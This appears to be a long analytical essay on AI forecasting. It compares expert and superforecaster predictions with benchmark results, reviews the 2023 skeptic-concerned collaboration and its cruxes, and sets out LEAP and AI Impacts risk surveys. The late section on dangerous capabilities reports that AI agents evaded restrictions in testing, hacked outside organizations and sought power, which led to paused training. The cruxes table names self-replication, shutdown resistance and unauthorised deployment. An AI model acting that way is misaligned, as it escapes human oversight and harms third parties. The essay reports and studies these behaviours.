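The longer-run answers look even more cautious. If the horizon grows from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December, it doubles about every seven months, and at that pace it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. The median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts either expect progress to slow sharply after 2026 or did not check one answer against the other. Forecasters could easily keep believing in slow progress this way, accepting the latest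 results but expecting the trend to fade soon.

Another underestimate came from a survey in November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that the median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress.

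What seemed to be five years of progress in a few weeks was measured on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader pointed out beneath the institute's post. The four best earlier models had each solved one, but they had solved three different problems between them. Two or three problems account for the whole gap between 14% and 33%. Still, panelists were predicting the best score, and an unusually high score is more likely on a small set of problems, so a careful forecaster should have allowed for one. Some panelists did expect much higher scores, and a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

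The experts' forecast for FrontierMath also looks low. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected a score of 75% on the benchmark's first three tiers by 2030. By the end of 2025, the best score was already 40.7%.

Superforecasters seem to have underestimated AI even at forecasting. In a survey published in February 2026, panelists predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the median predictions as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Superforecasters were then well ahead on questions from prediction platforms, with an error score of 0.40 compared with 0.59 for the best AI. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*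 reports that by July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and one from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on the prediction-platform questions.

Parity falls short of a win for AI. The human score also dates from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would do on newer questions. Some superforecasters had said in advance that an early AI win would mean little. They argued that many of the questions reward quick access to data, and that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually win by luck. Good Judgment, which reports these objections, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in raising the objections.

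But a separate contest on Metaculus had a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks it is close.

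### People who already expected fast progress

One group that mostly expected fast progress predicted benchmark scores fairly well. Around the start of 2025, a website called the AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly its followers on X and newsletter readers, how AI would develop that year. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

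| Measure | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

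Two forecasts were almost exactly right, and only one benchmark forecast was too high. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that later forecasts were generally more bullish. The sample was also self-selected, and the forecasts covered only one year, so comparing the survey with LEAP wouldn't be fair.

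The underestimate of revenue is more surprising. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but that doesn't explain the gap. Revenue grew almost fivefold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have produced at most about $19 billion even from the correct figure.

Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected them sooner. A forecaster can predict benchmark scores accurately and still think AGI is far off because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to what AI can do in practice. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, as someone who expects AGI to take decades for this reason. Forecasters like him could raise their benchmark forecasts a lot without changing their AGI dates.

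Some people who expected AGI very soon have also moved their dates later. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research writes that AGI before 2029 now seems substantially less likely to him. He had thought that AI might complete eight-hour tasks half the time by the time he wrote, but progress in 2025 was only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

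Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which publishes regular timeline updates, moved the other way in early 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. By their definition, an automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The Redwood researcher's change of mind gives little support to people who expect slow progress, because AGI could arrive a decade after 2029 and still come well before LEAP's median dates.

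## What did skeptics say in 2023 would change their minds?

A forecaster can come to expect faster AI progress without becoming more worried about AI, because a low risk estimate may not depend on progress being slow. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a small group of skeptics which events would raise their risk estimates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would bring their views closer.

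### Eight weeks of argument

The institute chose eleven skeptics from among the XPT participants who had put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It looked for them first through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and then searched more widely.

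The two groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion. The XPT defined extinction differently, so its estimates are not directly comparable with these.

Participants debated on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, where they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The skeptics also read background material on AI risk, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

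The skeptics seem to have understood the case for worrying about AI, though some readers of the XPT results had suspected that superforecasters did not. In a survey at the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the skeptics' summaries of the concerned group's case largely matched what that group wrote itself. Several skeptics listed the speed of recent progress among the best arguments for concern. One, whom the institute gave the alias Eve, wrote that AI had developed far faster than most forecasts suggested, even fairly recent ones. At least some skeptics therefore already knew in 2023 that forecasts of AI progress had been too low, and still kept their low risk estimates.

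### Whose estimates moved, and why

The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, so the skeptics had just seen a major advance. They then had two months to discuss it with people who found it alarming.

Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. The largest rise, from 0.4% to 1.1%, came from a participant who had begun to worry about a period in which AI systems would have growing control over people without yet being clearly superior to them. Another went from 0.1% to 0.12%, partly because AI might become so useful that people would deploy it where it could do serious harm. A third, who went from 0.05% to 0.07%, made the clearest reference to fast progress, writing that AI was advancing faster than people's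 efforts to handle it responsibly.

The largest fall was from 3% to 2%. This skeptic had first become more worried after discussing whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek power, but then lowered the estimate because they expected regulation to restrict open-source work and AI technology to stagnate. The expectation of slow progress clearly affected this skeptic's risk estimate, although it accounted for only part of a one-point change.

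One skeptic put the risk at 0.000001%, but also thought there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their mind, almost certainly toward more worry. The skeptic noticed that these forecasts were inconsistent, because someone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now. They multiplied the estimate by ten, and later changed it again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

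In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected, or that regulation now seemed more likely to help. One of them dropped from 60% to 30%. The events of spring 2023 seem to have reassured the concerned group more than they alarmed the skeptics.

### How much an answer is worth

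The institute and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one with a deadline around 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. Those two numbers and a participant's original estimate of catastrophe determine what that estimate should become if the event doesn't happen. Participants had about ten minutes for most questions and about an hour for four.

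Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, a measure of how much a person expects to learn from the answer. A question scores highly if a reasonably likely answer would change the person's estimate a lot, so a question about a terrifying event scores low if the event has almost no chance of happening.

They illustrate this with an imaginary skeptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of some event at 20%. If the event happens, the skeptic's estimate of the risk rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances, is 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%, or about 1%. This average has to match the current estimate, for the same reason that the skeptic above had to raise theirs.

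The size of each change comes from a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an estimate that moves from *q* to *p*, it is

*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

With base-10 logarithms, the rise to 3.37% comes to 0.0076 and the fall to 0.41% comes to 0.0010. The value of information is the weighted average, 0.2 × 0.0076 + 0.8 × 0.0010, or about 0.0023. Finding out for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth about 0.024 to this person, which is the maximum, so the question is worth about 9.5% of that.

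No participant gave exactly these numbers, but they illustrate how informative the skeptics' best questions were. The median skeptic's single most useful question was worth 9.53% of the maximum. Skeptics differed on which question was most useful, so no question was worth nearly that much to the group as a whole.

Very low estimates also limit how much people can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can think there is at most a one-in-ten chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%. If they thought the chance was higher, their estimate should already be above 0.1%.

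### What would worry the skeptics

The table gives the skeptics' medians for some of the events that mattered most to them. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't average out as neatly as in the imaginary case.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
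| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.90% |
| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| A leading AI model shows that it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | 5% | 0.22% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
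| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| AI causes two large disasters, the second much worse than the first | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

The top-ranked event is almost circular, since most of these skeptics were superforecasters themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably meant that if people whose reasoning they trust become worried, something alarming must have happened. The skeptics didn't extend this trust to the other side. Of the nine who answered, seven said it would make no difference if leading AI safety researchers halved their own estimates.

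The other events match the arguments that skeptics made in the XPT. Those who think it would be physically very hard to kill everyone would worry more if new lethal technology appeared, and those who doubt that AI systems will seek power would worry more if one did. The skeptics generally wanted evidence of dangerous behavior and gave little weight to theories that predict it.

For the question about evaluators to resolve yes, METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organization would have to conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make workable plans for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The evidence would have to come from the real world or from tests that closely simulate it.

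For the skeptics, this question ranks second by value of information as a share of each person's maximum, but only eighth by median value of information. It ranks eighth mainly because the median skeptic gave the event a 1% chance, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant. If the concerned group's probabilities were used instead, the question's value to the skeptics would be more than a hundred times higher, and it would rank second by median value too.

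Two skeptics said that such a finding would raise their estimates to 5%, one from 0.5% and the other from 0.02%. The second, Kim, feared that a single mistake or malicious person could release an AI virus that nobody could track down. Others were less impressed. James pointed out that a model might barely pass the test, that passing wouldn't mean it would harm anyone, and that people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards. The size of the typical change is uncertain because the main results give the skeptics' median after a positive finding as 1%, while an appendix gives 0.25%, which is also the median from a ten-minute version of the question.

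Of all the questions due by 2030, this one would narrow the gap between the two groups the most, but only slightly. For the median pair of participants, the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the possibility that evaluators find nothing, which would make the concerned group less worried.

### Why most capability milestones mattered little

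Skeptics who doubted AI risk mainly because they thought progress would be slow should have become much more worried if AI passed difficult milestones by 2030, but few of them expected their concern to rise that much.

| Milestone by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
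| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| AI writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 5% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| A robot assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| The computing power needed for a top benchmark score falls 100-fold in a month | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
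| AI writes a better AI programmer without being asked and deploys it without permission | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |

For every milestone except the last, the median value of information among skeptics was zero or too small to matter. For most of these milestones, at least half the skeptics who answered would not have changed their estimates at all. Some of the median conditional estimates are still two or three times the alternative, which is possible because the two medians can come from different people. The last milestone involves an AI acting without permission, so it is partly a test of dangerous behavior.

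The coding question is the most revealing because the skeptics thought the milestone was likely, giving it a 70% chance compared with the concerned group's 65%. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.12% whether or not AI reached it.

AI may be close to reaching the milestone in the forecasting question. By July 2026, several systems had roughly matched superforecasters on the institute's own test, though that test differs from the contest participants had in mind. Even if AI clearly won that contest, the median answer from 2023 implies a risk estimate of only 0.20%.

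The institute asked about each event separately and never asked what participants would think if several happened together. A skeptic unmoved by AI that writes excellent code might react differently if AI also did original mathematics and ran its own experiments. Adding up the small changes in the table can't predict how that skeptic would respond.

Economic growth also mattered little. If the US economy grew by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, the median skeptic's estimate would stay at 0.10%. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk, and some noted that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

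Participants also considered a more extreme scenario, in which world output in some year before 2071 exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The median skeptic gave this a 2% chance, compared with 43% for the concerned group, and would raise their risk estimate to 0.50% if it happened. People within both groups disagreed about which way such growth should move the estimate. Of the 22 participants, ten thought it would mean more risk, eight less and four no change. Some reasoned that AI powerful enough to transform the economy is powerful enough to be dangerous. Others thought that if people could direct AI to produce that much growth, they must have learned to control it.

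Some evidence suggests that the skeptics' estimates depended on the pace of progress. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, the median skeptic would cut the risk estimate to 0.05%, about half its usual value. Most of the individual advances on the list, however, would hardly worry them.

### Powerful AI by 2100, but humans in charge until 2450

In a survey on long-term outcomes, the median skeptic gave "powerful AI" a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. The institute defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists.

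The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and hold at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics said it would never happen.

The institute interviewed some of the skeptics about why they expected such a long delay. They said that the last few percent of tasks might matter a great deal and take much longer to automate, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought that physical skills would lag behind mental ones, and that an AI without good robots would struggle to gain control of resources. Some doubted that an AI could learn everything it would need from reading text. Society might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find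 it too expensive. The median skeptic gave that outcome a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

Most of these are claims about slow change, though few concern the kinds of progress that benchmarks measure. A skeptic could accept that AI will soon outperform people at mathematics and programming and still expect robotics, adoption and the transfer of power to take centuries. James said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

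In the same survey, the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low human well-being. The skeptics put the chance of at least one of these happening in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. For the years before 2100, the skeptics gave only 7.6%, while the concerned group gave 35%. Much of the dispute was therefore about when AI will become dangerous, although the skeptics also thought extinction much less likely than other disasters.

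### How far to trust the answers

After the results came out, some readers objected that the institute had chosen the skeptics for their low estimates, so failing to persuade them was weak evidence of how superforecasters in general would respond. Others replied that the skeptics could still have found weaknesses in their reasoning during all those hours and raised their estimates by a few points. The XPT's superforecasters, who weren't chosen for their skepticism, hadn't changed their estimates much either.

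The reply is partly convincing. Together, the two projects suggest that discussion alone rarely changes superforecasters' minds about AI risk. But the 2023 skeptics had already kept their low estimates through months of debate in the XPT, so they were probably among the people least likely to revise them. We can't tell from their reaction how a typical superforecaster would respond to 80 hours of study.

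Selection is less of a problem for the cruxes, since the aim was to find out what would move skeptics. The small number of participants is a bigger problem. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the eleven skeptics to test whether the ranking of questions held. The question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but the order of many lower-ranked questions was mostly noise.

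People may also be bad at predicting what will change their minds. Members of the concerned group often said that new AI policies would have little effect on their estimates. Within weeks, some lowered their estimates substantially because policymakers were paying attention to AI risk. If skeptics are no better at predicting their own reactions, their conditional estimates show what they considered relevant in 2023 but are only a rough guide to what they would do later.

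### Had the dangerous capabilities appeared by late 2026?

As of October 2026, AI seems to have met the evaluators' test only in part. AI companies have disclosed that their agents got around restrictions during tests and training and broke into the systems of outside organizations. Breaking into computers is one way to acquire resources, and getting around restrictions is a step toward evading shutdown. Independent evaluators have investigated some of these incidents, and government testers have seen related behavior in simulations.

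But to meet the test, a model must also be able to plan its own replication and resist shutdown. The companies report that they contained the agents or stopped the training runs, and no evaluator appears to have concluded that a model has all three abilities under realistic conditions. Even so, the 1% chance that the median skeptic gave to such a finding by the end of 2030 now looks too low.

In one respect, the incidents are more serious than the test required. Blake, a skeptic, gave the finding a 15% chance because evaluators might push a model into behavior that only looked dangerous. Blake would have given a far lower figure if the AI had to do these things unprompted and in the real world. Some of the recent break-ins come closer to that stricter standard, since the agents attacked real organizations that had no part in the exercise.

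Another of the skeptics' cruxes was whether an AI system that cost at least $10 million would seek power and lead its developers to try to disable or destroy it. This may already have occurred. Unprompted hacking counted as seeking power, and companies have paused training and held back a model because of such behavior. The skeptics had given the event only a 5% chance by 2030, though it is debatable whether a pause amounts to disabling a system.

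The skeptics' 2023 answers imply only a modest response to that event, with a median risk estimate of 0.20%. A full positive finding from evaluators would matter more. If it moved a skeptic from 0.1% to 1%, that would be a tenfold increase, but 1% is still a twentieth of the concerned group's final median.

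## Did estimates of AI catastrophe and extinction rise after 2022?

The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have asked the XPT's forecasters the same questions again and published the results, which would be the clearest way to learn whether they became more worried. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* mentions plans for further rounds of the tournament, but no results from one seem to exist. The institute scored the XPT's short-run forecasts in 2025, but the summary of its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* contains no new estimates of long-term risk.

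A few XPT participants did give later estimates. The eleven skeptics in the 2023 project had all taken part in the XPT, and their median estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. But the institute had picked them for their low estimates, and they finished the project before most of the progress that XPT forecasters had underestimated.

That leaves two weaker kinds of evidence. In 2026, LEAP's panelists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, and XPT participants had earlier answered a very similar question. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine learning researchers four times since 2016, but it didn't follow the same people from one survey to the next.

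### LEAP's estimates of AI catastrophe

LEAP's ninth survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the same threshold the Forecasting Research Institute used in the XPT. They made separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress through 2030.

The experts and superforecasters also gave estimates without either assumption. The experts' medians appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The superforecasters' medians come from *Bloomberg*, in which the Greek news site Insider.gr describes a Bloomberg article.

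| Group | Progress through 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts | No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts | Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters | No assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts thought a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. They thought one by 2030 was about twelve times as likely, though both estimates were small. Insider.gr reports that both groups' estimates roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress, which would put the median superforecaster's estimate at about 5% by 2100. The experts' estimate for 2030, however, more than tripled.

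Forecasters with high and low estimates agreed that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to impose safeguards. The possible causes forecasters described included engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict that AI makes worse, and an AI that turns on humanity. One forecaster thought deaths on this scale would probably involve human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role.

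Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, it has an even chance of happening by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

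Superforecasters therefore considered a major AI disaster by 2050 about eighty times as likely as an AI catastrophe, while experts considered it about thirty times as likely. Both groups thought AI would probably do serious harm, but superforecasters were more confident that the harm would stay limited.

Panelists also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. With no assumption about the pace of progress, the median expert estimate was 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the estimate for 2100 was 15%. The institute then calculated how much of the total risk each panelist attributed to AI. Among experts, the median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress.

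Experts expected rapid AI progress to make less difference to some other dangers. The median expert expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is rapid, 52% more than the $46 billion expected if it is slow. Experts also gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid.

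### What "slow" and "rapid" mean

The institute wrote slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for LEAP's first survey in 2025, and its 2026 descriptions of the slow and rapid scenarios are similar to the 2025 versions. All three scenarios concern what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not people choose to use it. For a capability to count, an AI system must be about as reliable as human professionals and cost no more than they do.

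In the slow scenario that Murphy and colleagues gave panelists, AI is a capable assistant. It can:

- write literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, but rarely solve difficult problems in new ways;
- handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours;
- produce a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label, but not a full-length novel without heavy rewriting;
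- make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, using a robot that is slower than most people and sometimes needs help.

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The 2025 description includes writing Pulitzer-worthy novels and independently developing new cures for cancer.

Panelists in the first survey had to choose among the three scenarios, none of which described a world in which AI barely improves. One reader argued that even the slow scenario was far too ambitious and came close to AGI, and pointed out that the Metaculus crowd did not expect household robots like the ones in that scenario until 2032. One of the researchers behind LEAP replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow". He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

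The reply works for the 2025 question but is less helpful for the catastrophe estimates, which required panelists to imagine a particular future and judge how dangerous it would be. A panelist who read the slow scenario as a large advance may have given a higher estimate than they would have for a world in which AI stalls. Someone who thought AI could already do most of what the scenario describes would have been imagining something close to a stall. By May 2026, AI could complete three-hour software tasks about 80% of the time on METR's test, so at least the software part of the scenario no longer looked distant.

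The same reader found the error that led the Forecasting Research Institute to stop describing shares of the panel as probabilities. The institute corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The mistake doesn't affect the 2026 catastrophe estimates, because panelists made them assuming that a scenario had happened. But it means readers can't calculate the experts' overall estimate by multiplying the 23% and 28% that experts gave for the rapid and slow scenarios in 2025 by the matching catastrophe estimates.

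The scenarios also stop in 2030, while two of the three catastrophe estimates run to 2050 and 2100. A panelist could assume slow progress until 2030 and still expect it to speed up afterwards. If the experts had been asked to assume slow progress for the whole century, their estimate might have been lower than 2%.

### How the estimates compare with 2022

The superforecasters' long-run estimates were nearly the same in the XPT (2022) and LEAP (2026). Their median rose from 2.13% to 2.4% for 2100 and from 0.73% to 0.88% for 2050. Differences this small could easily arise because different people answered.

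The estimate for 2030 rose much more, from 0.01% to 0.1%, even though the period it covered had shrunk from about eight years to less than five. The implied risk per year therefore rose nearly twentyfold. It's hard to know how much this increase means, since one forecaster may write 0.01% and another 0.1% to express much the same belief.

The small change for 2050 is more surprising, because superforecasters gave AGI a 20.5% chance of arriving by about 2050 in the XPT and a roughly 40% chance in LEAP. If most of the risk comes from AGI, and AGI is just as dangerous as before, doubling its chance of arriving by mid-century should roughly double the risk, but the risk estimate rose by only a fifth. The surveys defined AGI differently, so its chance of arriving may not really have doubled. Even so, the figures suggest that superforecasters either came to see AGI as less dangerous or had never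 tied their risk estimates closely to when it would arrive.

The experts' median for 2100 fell from 12% in the XPT to 5% in LEAP, but this is very weak evidence that experts became less worried. The XPT figure came from 30 AI specialists, while LEAP's panel is much larger and broader, so its experts may always have been less worried. The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed from nearly sixfold to about twofold, probably also because the expert panels differed.

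A change in who took part could also hide a real change among superforecasters. If LEAP recruited less worried superforecasters than the XPT did, people who took part in both might have raised their estimates while the medians stayed almost the same. Ruling that out would require surveying the same people both times.

The experts' 10% estimate assumes rapid progress and is not their current overall estimate. XPT participants made no assumption about the speed of progress, so only the LEAP estimates that also make none are comparable with theirs.

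LEAP's survey had no question about extinction, so it can't show whether superforecasters still give AI extinction a 0.38% chance. In 2022 they thought an AI catastrophe was more than five times as likely as AI extinction. If that ratio still held, their 2026 estimate for catastrophe would imply a 0.43% chance of extinction by 2100. But the ratio could have changed if, for example, they now think AI could more easily kill the last survivors.

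A more basic objection is that these numbers are too unreliable to be worth comparing. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its authors republished in October 2026, argues that no validated model supports such estimates and that they make vague intuitions look precise. One of its authors advises LEAP and considers the project extremely valuable, so he objects to forecasts of extinction from AI and similar outcomes, not to forecasting in general.

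This is a good reason not to base policy on whether the risk is 2% or 3%. It matters less for judging whether people became more worried, because a guess can still reflect what someone believes. If superforecasters had become much more alarmed, their median would probably have risen well above 2.4%, even if none of them could justify their number.

### Four surveys of machine learning researchers

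AI Impacts has asked researchers both when they expect human-level AI and how likely they think a terrible outcome is, so its surveys can be used to check whether the two answers changed together. Katja Grace has led the surveys, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* says took place in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

For the question about timing, respondents estimated when the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 50%. HLMI exists when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives the estimated dates for all four years.

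| Survey | Even chance of HLMI by | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% (different question) |
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

In the last three surveys, researchers estimated the chance that advances in AI will lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the full question and gives the 2023 results from 1,321 answers. In the 2016 survey, researchers instead estimated the chance that HLMI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, with human extinction given as an example.

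Risk estimates did not rise most when timelines shortened most. The largest change in timelines came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 12 years earlier, but their median risk estimate stayed at 5%. Over the next year, they moved the forecast up by only five more years, and their median risk estimate doubled to 10%.

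The doubling of the median exaggerates how much opinion changed. The average estimate rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their answers. Across the three versions of the question AI Impacts asked in 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance. If slightly fewer had done so, the median would have been below 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% gave at least 10% in 2023, depending on the question. Researchers probably did become somewhat more worried between 2023 and 2024.

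Their answers about the pace of AI development show a similar pattern. AI Impacts asked what global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% wanted faster progress, 34% wanted slower progress and 29% preferred the current pace. The share who wanted much slower progress had risen noticeably, from 5% to 9%, but was still small.

The HLMI dates are also sensitive to how the question is worded, which makes them less reliable. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years later than their date for every task. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so it's hard to see why the answers differ so much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years in the 2023 survey. The change from year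 to year is more informative than any one date, because AI Impacts kept the wording of the HLMI question the same.

Changes in who answered could still explain part of the trend. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published at six leading venues the year before. About 10% replied, and the group analyzed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers worried about AI may have been more willing to respond. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since these companies now publish less at such venues.

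*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much the choice of respondents can affect survey results. Before an event about AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are unusual, and a survey with a low response rate can have a milder form of the same selection bias.

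The surveys provide little evidence about AI risk skeptics in particular. The median researcher's estimate was well above the skeptics' 1% threshold even in 2022. However, the AI Impacts question has no deadline and also covers permanent disempowerment, so people should give it a higher probability than extinction by 2100. Researchers who give high estimates also may not think about extinction often. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, mentioned in Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

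### Events after the surveys closed

AI Impacts' respondents answered before the events of 2025 and 2026, including the gold-level Olympiad results. LEAP's panelists knew about those results and about Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, but not about most of the alarming incidents of 2026. On June 12, two days after their survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

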